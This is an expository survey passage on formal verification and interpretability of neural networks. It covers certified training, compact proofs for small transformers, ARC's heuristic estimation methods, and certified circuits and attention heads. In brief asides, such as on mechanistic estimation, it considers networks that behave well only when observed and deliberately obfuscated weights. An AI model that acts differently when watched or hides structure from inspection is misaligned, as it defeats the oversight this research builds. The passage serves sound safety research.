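| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

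Certified training makes networks easier to verify but lowers their accuracy. Ordinary training gives well over 90 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Certified training gives about 84 per cent for changes of 2/255 and only 57 per cent for changes of 8/255. The verifier can usually reach an answer on the resulting networks. Across all six, 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks (5 per cent) timed out, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of running time.

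Because of the timeouts, the results in the second row don't establish which network is more robust. Robustness was proved for 60 per cent of images on the wide network and 66 per cent on the ordinary one. If every image that timed out were robust, the figures would be almost 75 per cent for the wide network and 73 per cent for the ordinary one.

For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these tasks across the whole range of difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20.

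### The distance to language models

GPT-2 small, the 2019 language model in Ataei's experiments, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG-16. Current language models are far larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their models.

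Parameter counts understate the difference, because a language model applies the same weights to every token. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks with 3,072 hidden neurons each. For its maximum input of 1,024 tokens, a verifier has to bound 12 × 3,072 × 1,024 neuron values, or about 38 million. That is nearly three times as many as in VGG-16, not counting attention.

The vision transformers in the competition are closer to language models in design, but their proposers made them unusually small so that tools could handle them. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and about 75,000 parameters. They also use a simpler form of normalisation than most transformers. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 problems unsolved. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin ran branch and bound on one of these models, memory use peaked at about 1 GB, although the model has only 0.3 MB of weights.

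In the competition's sentence benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. One task is to recognise when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The property covers a box of inputs containing the numbers for several rewordings of the same question. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 1,080 problems, but the proofs apply only to the small classifier and only to inputs inside these boxes.

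Memory would be a problem even for GPT-2 small. Between blocks, the model represents each token by 768 numbers, so 1,024 tokens require 786,432. A full matrix of linear coefficients relating one such layer to another would have about 620 billion entries and take 2.5 terabytes, more than thirty times the memory of the graphics processor that ran Scepter. Computing the matrix a few rows at a time would save memory, but the tool would still have to compute every row.

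## Case studies of proofs built from an understood mechanism

A general-purpose verifier doesn't use any information about how a network does its task. Someone who has worked out how one network does its task can write a checking program for that network alone, skipping the cases that the explanation makes unnecessary. Gross and colleagues tried this on their transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers. Their proofs establish a minimum accuracy over all possible inputs, rather than robustness around one input.

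### From an explanation to a proof

Each proof consists of a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number b, and a theorem that b is never higher than the network's true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Running the program on a trained network completes the proof that its accuracy is at least b. Researchers use an explanation of how the network works to choose the program's calculations. The theorem holds even if that explanation is wrong, but b will then be low.

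Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the work needed to run the program that computes the bound b, either as a count of arithmetic operations or as a formula for how the work grows. The tightness of the bound is b divided by the true accuracy. The shortest possible proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent, which is the loosest bound. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. A good explanation of the network should give a tighter bound for the same amount of work.

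### How the Max-of-4 model works

The model reads K = 4 numbers from 0 to 63 and scores each of the v = 64 possible answers. It represents each number as a list of d = 32 values, and it has a single attention head and no ReLUs. The query-key part of the head determines how much the last number in the sequence attends to each of the four. The output-value part determines how much each attended number adds to the score of each answer. The last number also affects the scores through a direct path that does not use attention.

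Gross and colleagues trained 151 such models from different random starts, and the models answered 99.92 per cent of sequences correctly on average. They all work in much the same way. A number that is larger by one gets about 3.4 times as much attention, so for the sequence 10, 12, 9, 11 the attention weights are about 6, 71, 2 and 21 per cent. The output-value part then copies the numbers, with each adding about 22 points more to its own answer than to the average other answer. In this sequence, 12 therefore scores roughly (0.71 − 0.21) × 22 = 11 points higher than 11. The direct path, with typical entries of about 2.5, is too weak to reverse the result.

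Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6. This matters only if all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one sequence in 7,000.

### Shorter proofs and looser bounds

The brute-force proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, which takes about 2⁴⁷ operations (140 trillion). The first large reduction comes from the form of attention. To check that the correct answer beats a wrong one, the proof subtracts the wrong answer's score from the correct answer's and multiplies the difference by the sum of exponentials in the softmax. This sum is positive, so the sign stays the same. The result is a total with one term for each number in the sequence. The total for 9, 12, 10, 11 is exactly halfway between the totals for 9, 12, 9, 11 and 10, 12, 10, 11, so if the model gets both of those right, it also gets the first one right.

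The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³ (about 262,000) such triples. The order of the numbers has a small effect, so the program assumes the worst order. It also calculates the model's tables once and looks values up instead of running the model each time. Together, these steps cut the work by a factor of about four million and lower the bound to 95.3 per cent.

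The program can avoid checking every triple only by using the discovery that attention rises with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number. A number far below the largest gets little attention, so the program treats all such numbers as one group and assigns each one the most harmful output-value entries in the group. It also replaces the last number's direct path with the worst direct path of any number. This leaves only pairs to check, but the program now combines worst cases that may never occur in the same sequence.

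The program can recover much of the loss by moving an average of one function into the other before minimising each separately. For example, let f = y and g = −y + z/10, where y runs from 0 to 10 and z is 0 or 1. The true minimum of f + g is 0, but minimising f and g separately gives −10, because y can be 0 in one and 10 in the other. If the program first moves the average of g over z, which is −y + 0.05, from g into f, the two minimums are −0.05 and 0.05, and the bound is exactly 0.

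Another simplification applies to the 64 by 64 matrix of attention scores. One pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for nearly all the variation in the matrix, so 64 numbers can closely approximate it. The program then has to bound the approximation error. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| What the program checks | Growth of the work | Operations | Proved accuracy (%) |
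|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | v^(K+1)·K·d | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92 |
| Triples | v³·K² | 2²⁵ | 95.3 |
| Pairs | v²·K² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 70.2 |
| Pairs, without the averaging trick | v²·K² + v²·d | 2²¹ | 34.9 |
| Pairs, attention scores as one pattern | v²·K² + v·d² + v²·d | 2²² | 67.5 |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the remainder | v²·K² + v·d² + v²·d | 2²² | 28.4 |
| Pairs, direct path as one pattern with the cruder bound | v²·K² + v·d + v²·d | 2²¹ | 0.0003 |

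Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies: brute force, the one for triples and 100 variants of the one for pairs. The single-pattern versions save no operations at this size and only remove one source of growth. The term v²·d remains because nobody found a way to describe the output-value table more briefly than by multiplying it out. Gross and colleagues think this supports their idea, since the part of the model they could not compress is also the part they understood least.

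Proof strategies that use more of the explanation give looser bounds, because every simplification discards information. Comparing models under the same strategy is fairer. In that comparison, the models whose attention scores come closest to a single pattern tend to have the tightest bounds.

The proof by triples saves more computation, compared with brute force, as the sequence gets longer. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, which is too many to run. The proof by triples took less than two minutes and established an average accuracy of at least 88.4 per cent.

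### Compounding structureless errors

Subtracting the main patterns from a weight matrix may leave a remainder that looks like noise. If nobody knows of any structure in it, a short proof has to assume that each remainder causes the largest error its size allows. Gross and colleagues call the result "compounding structureless errors" and consider it the main obstacle to larger proofs.

The attention-score table is a product of four matrices, with 32 values passing from each to the next. Suppose that every entry left over in each matrix is either 0.1 or −0.1. One entry in the product of these remainders is a sum over 32³ = 32,768 paths, and each path contributes 0.0001 or −0.0001. If all the signs agree, the sum is 3.28. If the signs are random, its typical size is

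√32,768 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.018,

about 180 times smaller. In the trained models, a step of one between numbers changes the attention score by about 1.24, so an error of 3.28 could cancel a difference of two, while 0.018 would hardly matter. A program could find the true sum by multiplying the matrices, but that is the work the short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues bounded the four remainders separately, the result was orders of magnitude above the real error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

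Depth makes this worse, because each layer can amplify the errors it receives, as in the chain of tent maps.

### Two rival explanations of one network

Compact proofs can also help decide between explanations. One test case is a network that learns a group operation, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two research teams had studied this kind of network and described different algorithms. One said the network works with matrices that represent the rearrangements, and the other said it sorts the rearrangements into subsets called cosets. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites this as a case where researchers had no agreed way to choose between two accounts that looked valid but could not both be right.

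*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposes a third account and converts all three into proofs of minimum accuracy. The new account gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs, and the paper argues that the older ones leave part of the behaviour unexplained. The proofs are useful here because they measure the accounts in a way that doesn't depend on which one a researcher finds more natural. They add little as safety guarantees, because five objects have only 120 arrangements and the network can be tested on all 14,400 pairs of them.

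### Modular addition as numerical integration

The Max-of-4 model has no ReLUs, and Gross and colleagues named modular addition as the next step because it needs ReLUs. Yip and colleagues (2024) explain the ReLU layer of a modular addition network as numerical integration, in which each neuron adds one thin slice of the area under a curve.

A hand-built network for a 12-hour clock shows the idea. Let k = 2π/12, so that cos(ka) goes through one full cycle as the hour a goes round the clock. Give each neuron its own angle φ and the input cos(ka + φ) + cos(kb + φ), which equals

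2·cos(k(a − b)/2)·cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ).

Let the neuron's weight on answer c be cos(kc + 2φ). If the angles cover the circle densely, the sum over neurons becomes an integral. Its value is proportional to

|cos(k(a − b)/2)|·cos(k(a + b − c)),

which is largest when c is the correct sum.

With 20 evenly spaced angles, the sum differs from the integral by less than 3 per cent of the integral's peak for any a, b and c. An answer that is one hour off scores at most cos(30°), or 87 per cent of the peak, so the correct answer still scores highest after allowing for the error in both scores. The argument fails only when the first factor is zero, which happens for the 12 of the 144 pairs in which a and b are exactly six hours apart. The network's accuracy is therefore proved to be at least 132/144, or 91.7 per cent, without running it on any pair.

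In a trained network, the angles are not exactly evenly spaced and the weights are not exact cosines. A proof must also bound these deviations, which are structureless errors of the kind described above.

### Learned features in a language model

Writing each proof by hand limits the method to small models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate the proof from a crosscoder, a separate network that describes the activations across a model's layers with one shared list of features. A program would show that the features in one layer lead to the features in the next, then add up the errors. The model in the main experiments has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

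The resulting bounds are informative only within a single layer. For the whole model, the bound is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because each layer multiplies the error it receives by its steepest possible slope and then adds new error. Much of this new error comes from features that share a neuron.

The paper therefore trains crosscoders to reduce the interaction error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at a neuron accounts for about 30 per cent of the total on average. A penalty on interactions raised this to 60 per cent, and the crosscoder still reconstructed the activations almost as accurately. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the reconstruction's performance with the penalty, compared with 10 per cent without it.

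*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a general verifier to bound the error of learned features in GPT-2, but only one layer at a time. The verifier cannot propagate a set of inputs through the whole model, so each layer starts from a newly constructed set and errors do not compound across layers.

### Estimating behaviour without a proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K work, drew a different lesson from it, arguing in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proofs about large networks are unrealistic because a proof must allow for every incidental interaction between the parts. ARC proposes calculating a best guess from the weights instead, assuming that parts do not interact unless someone has pointed out a reason to expect it.

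The two-neuron example can show how this works. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent and every value from −1 to 1 is equally likely. Each neuron receives a value with mean 0 and variance 2/3. If we treat that value as normally distributed, the average of its ReLU is

√(2/3)/√(2π) ≈ 0.326,

and the estimated average of y is twice that, 0.651. The true average is 2/3. The estimate is about 2 per cent too low, and it needed neither samples nor a list of regions.

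The same assumption can also fail. The values x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are uncorrelated, and each exceeds 1 with probability 1/8. If we assume they are independent, the probability that both exceed 1 is 1/64, but the true probability is 0, because x1 would have to be greater than 1.

An estimator can capture such links by tracking cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with means and covariances and continues with relationships among three or more values. For a normal distribution, all cumulants beyond the second order are zero. Here the fourth-order cumulant that links the squares of the two values is −4/15, which indicates that the squares tend not to be large together.

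ARC calls such an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an extreme example. An estimator starts with an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling would put the average close to 1, but a mechanistic estimator should raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, unless it also receives an explanation of why the output is 1. This strict rule is meant for networks that behave well only when observed.

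ARC also has its own version of length and tightness, which it measures together in bits of "surprise". In its example, a logic circuit with eight inputs outputs "true" in all 256 cases. With no explanation, the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR, which is true three quarters of the time on random inputs, reduces the total to about 107. Noticing that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other reduces it to 23 and also proves that the output is always "true".

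### Estimates compared with sampling

A mechanistic estimate guarantees nothing about an individual network. It can be too high or too low, and new information can overturn it. Researchers have proved guarantees only about the average error over many networks with random weights.

Since 2025, ARC has judged its methods against random sampling. It conjectures that, given a suitable explanation, a mechanistic estimate can always be at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. In 2025 it reported methods that met this standard for several random mathematical problems, such as estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula.

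The main result so far is for fully connected networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pass cumulants through such a network, computing them exactly at linear layers and approximating them with a truncated series at activation functions. They prove that for layers of width n and a fixed depth, the method needs about n times less computation than sampling to reach the same small error. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions, so it does not strictly cover ReLUs.

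ARC tested its method on ReLU networks. For each network, it ran about 17 billion samples to estimate the true average, then compared the squared error of its method with that of sampling at equal numbers of operations. With 256 neurons per layer, the best versions of the method were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight layers, the most detailed version was less efficient than sampling. The code also often takes longer to run than sampling, because ARC has not optimised it.

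The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Sampling with that much computation is useless when the probability is well below 1 in 5,695. The new method had a typical error of less than 30 per cent for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, and it was the best method tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller.

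### Trained networks are harder

These methods depend on random weights. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026), training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and an estimator that tracks only low orders will miss them. A person or program has to identify which ones matter.

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) shows that this work is still at an early stage. It is a collection of tiny trained networks, including recurrent ones that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

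| Parameters | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy (%) | Result of ARC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5 | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3 | No estimate that matches sampling |

For the smallest network, ARC examined each linear region and found that the network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 sequences. The number of regions grows too fast for this to work on the largest network. There, ARC found that five of the 16 hidden neurons keep track of running maximums. Most of the other neurons have dense connections, and the approximation errors grow as the analysis includes more of them. ARC says that an analysis that matched sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough.

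ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compared ways to estimate how often a transformer produces a rare token. Methods that extrapolate from the model's activations were more accurate than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare token, was more accurate still.

### The case for and against insisting on proof

To show how much sampling an understanding of structure can avoid, ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, which would take about 10¹⁸ runs to confirm by sampling. But if they share a hidden cause, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Without a proof of independence, one can prove only the weaker bound of 10⁻⁶, which holds in either case.

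The best argument for insisting on proof is that an independence assumption can leave out a real link, and this argument is strongest where safety matters most. Training selects weights for their results, so it might create such a link. Someone could also hide one on purpose. In a 2026 overview, an ARC researcher notes that most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, reading them would not help. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as it forms during training, but has not worked out a method.

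Proofs also test explanations more strictly than heuristic estimates do. A researcher can choose assumptions that make a heuristic estimate match a known accuracy, but a sound lower bound cannot exceed the true accuracy, whatever the researcher assumes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared four interpretability methods using criteria from the philosophy of science and found compact proofs promising because they take many of those criteria into account.

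The argument against this approach is that a proof has to rule out coincidences, which can be impossible even when nobody doubts the conclusion. ARC's example is the digits of π. If they are treated as random, one in ten should be a zero. Every count so far fits this, but a proof seemed out of reach when ARC wrote in 2024. If much of a large network behaves like noise in this sense, worst-case bounds will be useless however well people understand the rest. The Max-of-4 results support this, since the bound dropped from 95 to 70 per cent even though the model had one layer and a known mechanism. ARC's heuristic estimate for the same model follows roughly the same steps as the proof by triples, but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them and comes much closer to the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues also suggest typical-case estimates as a possible way to avoid compounding errors.

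Researchers who give up on proof still need an explanation. The explanation of the 432-parameter network lacks an account of the other eleven neurons, which a proof would need too. ARC also doesn't expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for, which may be as large as the network.

In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the network by training, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes human researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

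## Tests of whether circuits and extracted models preserve behaviour

A compact proof shows how accurate a network is, but researchers who isolate a circuit usually want to know whether the circuit alone behaves like the whole network. The usual test is patching, which holds every component outside the circuit at a substitute value and compares the output with the original network's on a sample of inputs. The substitute may be zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on another input.

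In the two-neuron network, suppose someone proposes h1 alone as the circuit and patches h2 with zero. The circuit then outputs ReLU(x1 + x2), and its error equals h2, which is zero in the top and left triangles but reaches 2 at (1, −1). A sample from only those two triangles would show no error. Patching h2 with its average over the square, 1/3, lowers the largest error to 5/3 but makes the circuit wrong in the top and left triangles as well. The test result therefore depends on both the sample and the substitute value. Even a circuit that passes may be larger than necessary, and its components may not compute what the researcher thinks they do.

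### Bounding the difference over a region

Hadad and colleagues turn the comparison into a verification problem. They combine the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger model that gives both the same input. In the circuit's half, the components outside the circuit are fixed at constants. The larger model outputs both sets of scores, so the requirement that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most δ becomes a property of a single network. α,β-CROWN can then check this property for every input within a distance ε of an image.

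In the example, the circuit and the network both output 1 at (0.5, 0.5). If each input can change by up to 0.1, h2 can reach 0.2, so the largest difference is 0.2, at (0.6, 0.4). With a tolerance of 0.1, the circuit passes the test at the centre but fails it over the region.

Copying the circuit makes bound propagation less precise. h1 and its copy have the same value over the whole square, but the verifier treats them as two unstable neurons. It uses an upper line for one and a lower line for the other, so it can prove only that they differ by at most 1. Its bound on the circuit's total error is 3 for any choice of slopes, although the true maximum is 2. The verifier has to split the problem into cases to find the exact value.

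To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and try to remove one component at a time, working back from the last layer. They accept a removal only if the verifier proves the property. For comparison, they run the same search but check only the given images. Each circuit covers three images, which all come from one class in the classification tasks. The components are neurons in the digit network and convolutional filters in the other three networks. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network, with zero substituted for the output of each removed component.

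| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that hold over the region (%) | Size of certified circuit | Seconds per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5 | 19.2 | 2,971 |
| MNIST digits | 34 | 12.6 | 19.2 | 15.8 | 612 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 991 |
| Runway images | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 180 |

The sampled circuits took less than a third of a second each. The certified circuits hold over the region in every case, because the search requires a proof for each removal. (The paper counts 31 neurons in the digit network, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 add up to 34.)

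The certified circuits are only slightly larger than the sampled ones, but this depends on the size of the region. In the digit network, the average certified circuit has 14.5 neurons when each pixel can change by 0.005 and 28.8 when each can change by 0.05. At 0.05, none of the sampled circuits hold, but the certified circuit contains 85 per cent of the network and so explains little. The verifier has 45 seconds of branch and bound per query, and a component stays in the circuit if time runs out, so some circuits may be larger than necessary.

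The results also depend on the tolerance. For digits and photographs, the score of the correct class may differ by up to 2, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class. Hadad and colleagues also tried a condition tied more directly to the prediction, requiring the correct class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Of the sampled digit circuits, 73 per cent met this condition, and the certified circuits shrank to 12 neurons. Even then, a certificate covers only small regions around three images, so it does not show that the same circuit recognises the digit in other images.

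### Changing the components outside the circuit

A proof that substitutes zero for the outside components does not cover other substitutes. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the outside components can take any values the network gives them on inputs in a region. The larger model now has two inputs, x and z. The circuit reads x, and the outside components take the values the full network computes from z. The verifier checks that the circuit's output stays within δ of the network's output on x, for every z in the region.

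When x is (0.5, 0.5) and z is within 0.1 of it, h2 ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the circuit's error is at most 0.2. If z can be anywhere in the square, the error can reach 2.

Neither of the usual substitutes, zeros and averages, was reliable in this test. Circuits found with zero patching met the new guarantee in 38 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the network, and those found with averages in 33 to 63 per cent. Certified circuits were about the same size, and in the digit network they were smaller, with 17 neurons on average compared with 20 for zero patching. In the photograph network, however, they contained an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, and each search took about an hour and a half.

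### Four kinds of minimality

A smaller circuit is usually easier to understand, but a circuit can be minimal in several senses. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four of them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x1 and x2, and six components:

v1 = x2, v2 = v3 = x1, v4 = v5 = x1 XOR x2, v6 = 0.

Exclusive or (XOR) is 1 when an odd number of its arguments are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six components. Since v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output is always x2. A circuit is faithful if, with the removed components set to 0, it gives the same output as the network for each of the four inputs.

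| Kind | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | It has at least one component whose removal breaks it | v1 to v6 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v1 |

The circuit with v1, v2 and v3 is locally minimal because v2 and v3 cancel only when both are present. It is not subset-minimal, because removing both leaves v1, which is enough. The full set of six is only quasi-minimal, since v6 can be removed without any effect. The paper mistakenly gives v1 to v5 as its example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but removing any one of those five changes the output.

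Stronger kinds of minimality require more queries to the verifier. With n components, a binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in about log n queries, while repeated passes over the network find a locally minimal one in at most about n² queries. A single pass of n queries finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition, because v1 alone is faithful but v1 and v2 together are not.

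Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if a circuit must tolerate changes to both the input and the outside components. The proof assumes that the region for the outside components includes the region for the input, and that the network can produce any mixture of component values from different inputs. The second assumption is demanding. The two-neuron network doesn't meet it, because h1 and h2 can each equal 2 but never at the same time.

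Blocking sets can be used to find the smallest possible circuit. A blocking set is a group of components such that every faithful circuit contains at least one of them. If the blocking sets are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, then {a, c} is the smallest set with a member of each. Under the same condition as before, the smallest set with a member of every blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit. If only some of the blocking sets are known, this method gives a lower limit on the circuit's size. In tests on 50 digit images, with blocking sets of up to three neurons, some circuits from the single-pass search reached this limit, so no smaller circuit could be faithful. The number of candidate sets still grows exponentially in the worst case, as expected given how hard it is to find the smallest circuit.

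### Checking the steps inside an explanation

Comparing outputs doesn't show whether an explanation describes the network's intermediate steps correctly. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) propose axioms for checking this, based on abstract interpretation. They treat an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. After each step, an abstraction function translates the network's activations into the explanation's symbols, such as a list of clauses. A concretization function translates symbols back into activations.

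Under the axioms, each step must pass two tests. The equivalence test translates the network's state into symbols before the step, applies the explanation's version of the step, and checks that the result matches the network's translated state after the step. The replaceability test replaces the network's step with the explanation's version, translating the input into symbols and the output back, and checks that the network's final answer stays the same.

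Both tests also have a version that runs the explanation from the beginning up to that step. This version is needed because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong for 5 per cent of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong for half of them.

Each axiom must hold with probability at least 1 − ε for a randomly chosen input. This is weaker than soundness in abstract interpretation, where the description must include every possible behaviour. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε from a sample and report the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval. Their results therefore apply to typical inputs, with no guarantee for any particular one.

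### A transformer that solves logic puzzles

Palumbo and colleagues tested the axioms on a two-block transformer they had trained on 2-SAT, where each clause has two terms, as in "A or not B". Each formula had ten clauses and up to five variables. The model answered 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly.

They concluded that the first block reads the clauses and the second tries possible assignments, which is feasible because five variables allow only 32. Only 34 of the second block's 512 hidden neurons have a significant effect. Each of these responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and a strong response from any one of them is enough for the model to answer "satisfiable".

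The description of the first block passed the equivalence test on all 80,000 formulas in the test set when the order of the two terms in a clause was ignored. Replacing the block with this description changed at most 4.2 per cent of the answers.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of assignments and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives the upper limits on the error rates.

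| Test | Lists of assignments (%) | Decision trees (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one neuron's state is wrong | 30.9 | 18.2 |
| The answer changes after the replacement | 0.29 | 1.28 |

The lists are the simpler description and preserve the model's answers better, so anyone who tested only the answers would choose them. But they describe the model's neurons less accurately, and misdescribe at least one neuron for almost a third of the formulas.

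The results also depend on how the analyst translates between symbols and activations. A neuron counted as active if its value was above 0.5, but the replacement set active neurons to 2. Without this amplification, the replacement changed up to 25 per cent of the answers with decision trees and 13.5 per cent with lists.

The same problem arose with an earlier explanation of a modular addition network. The explanation passed the equivalence tests with no mismatches when two intermediate states counted as equal if they had the same effect on all later steps. When Palumbo and colleagues instead compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the second step failed, with an estimated error rate of 100 per cent. A flexible definition of equality can hide differences that the tests are meant to find.

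### Causal abstraction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues have been developing a related theory, causal abstraction, since 2021. Its main test is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input but replaces an internal value with the value it takes on a second input, makes the corresponding swap in the explanation, and checks whether the network and the explanation give the same output.

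Suppose an explanation of the two-neuron network swaps the neurons, giving h1 as ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 as ReLU(x1 + x2). It still predicts the correct output for every input, but an intervention exposes the mistake. If the network runs on (1, 1) with the value of h2 taken from (1, −1), it outputs 2 + 2 = 4, while the explanation predicts 0.

Palumbo and colleagues object that the test compares only outputs, so it does not directly check whether internal values match. They also point out that the theory has no concretization function, which replaceability requires. Geiger and colleagues suggested using the inverse of the abstraction function. Palumbo and colleagues reply that many activations can correspond to one symbol, so the inverse can be a set of activations, and running the network on a set may be infeasible.

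Another objection is that interventions can create states that never occur naturally. For example, no input in the square makes the network output 4. The best defence is that such states can separate two causes that normally occur together. A more serious problem is that a sufficiently complicated abstraction function could itself compute the results that the explanation attributes to the network. If a layer only copies the input, such a function could compute any intermediate result from that copy, and the layer would seem to contain the result. Restricting the functions to simple ones, such as linear maps, reduces this risk but may exclude correct explanations. The abstraction functions in the axioms have the same weakness.

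### Certified attention heads in GPT-2

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies set-based verification to individual attention heads in language models. It mainly checks whether the same token receives the most attention under any change of up to ε to each number in the tokens' embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent them). Softmax keeps scores in the same order, so the tool can work with the scores directly. For each rival token, it has to prove that the rival's score minus the leading token's score is always negative.

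An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so in the simplest case it is a quadratic function of the changes to the input. Zhang and colleagues represent it with a polynomial zonotope, which can contain both noise symbols and their products. If every symbol lies between −1 and 1, a quadratic expression is at most its constant, plus the absolute values of the linear and mixed coefficients, plus any positive coefficients of squares. For the earlier product of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, this rule gives the exact range, from −1 to 1, whereas the linear lower bound was −8. GPT-2 normalises its inputs before attention, which adds an error term.

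In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 small on 60 sentences with a repeated name. Earlier interpretability researchers had labelled both "duplicate-token heads", which attend from a repeated word to its earlier occurrence.

| Head | Expected pattern without changes | Certified at ε = 0.0005 (%) | At 0.001 (%) | At 0.002 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
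| 0.10 | 60 of 60 | 100 | 95 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues call this a robustness gap that inspecting single inputs cannot reveal. This is partly an overstatement, because head 0.1 showed the expected pattern in only 36 sentences even without any changes. A failed certificate also does not prove that the attention moves, since the bounds may be too loose.

The changes are also very small. In BERT-tiny, another language model, a change of 0.001 is about 3 per cent of the distance between the two closest tokens in its vocabulary. If distances in GPT-2 are similar, no certificate in the table covers replacing one word with another.

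A stable attention pattern also does not mean that a head is important. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 1,218 parameters and two heads per layer to find a marked token. The model did not need the head with the more stable attention. When they used the certificates to decide which head to remove, accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent over 20 training runs, compared with 78.5 per cent for a rule based on gradients.

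### Sampled errors and refuted certificates

To analyse a head in a later layer, the tool must carry the set of inputs through the earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues approximate those layers with a linear function and add a remainder to cover the error. A proof would require an upper limit on this error over the entire set, but they estimate it from 30 sampled points and multiply the estimate by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. The error could still be larger than this between the sampled points, so results beyond the first layer are not proofs, although the paper describes all its certified results as sound.

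The paper defends its claim by noting that the error also has a proven upper limit, and that the sampled estimate never exceeded 1.33 per cent of this limit in tests on a small transformer. This comparison does not support the claim, because an estimate can be far below a valid upper limit and also below the true error. Using the proven limit would make the results sound, but it was at least 75 times larger than the estimate, so the tool would probably certify much less.

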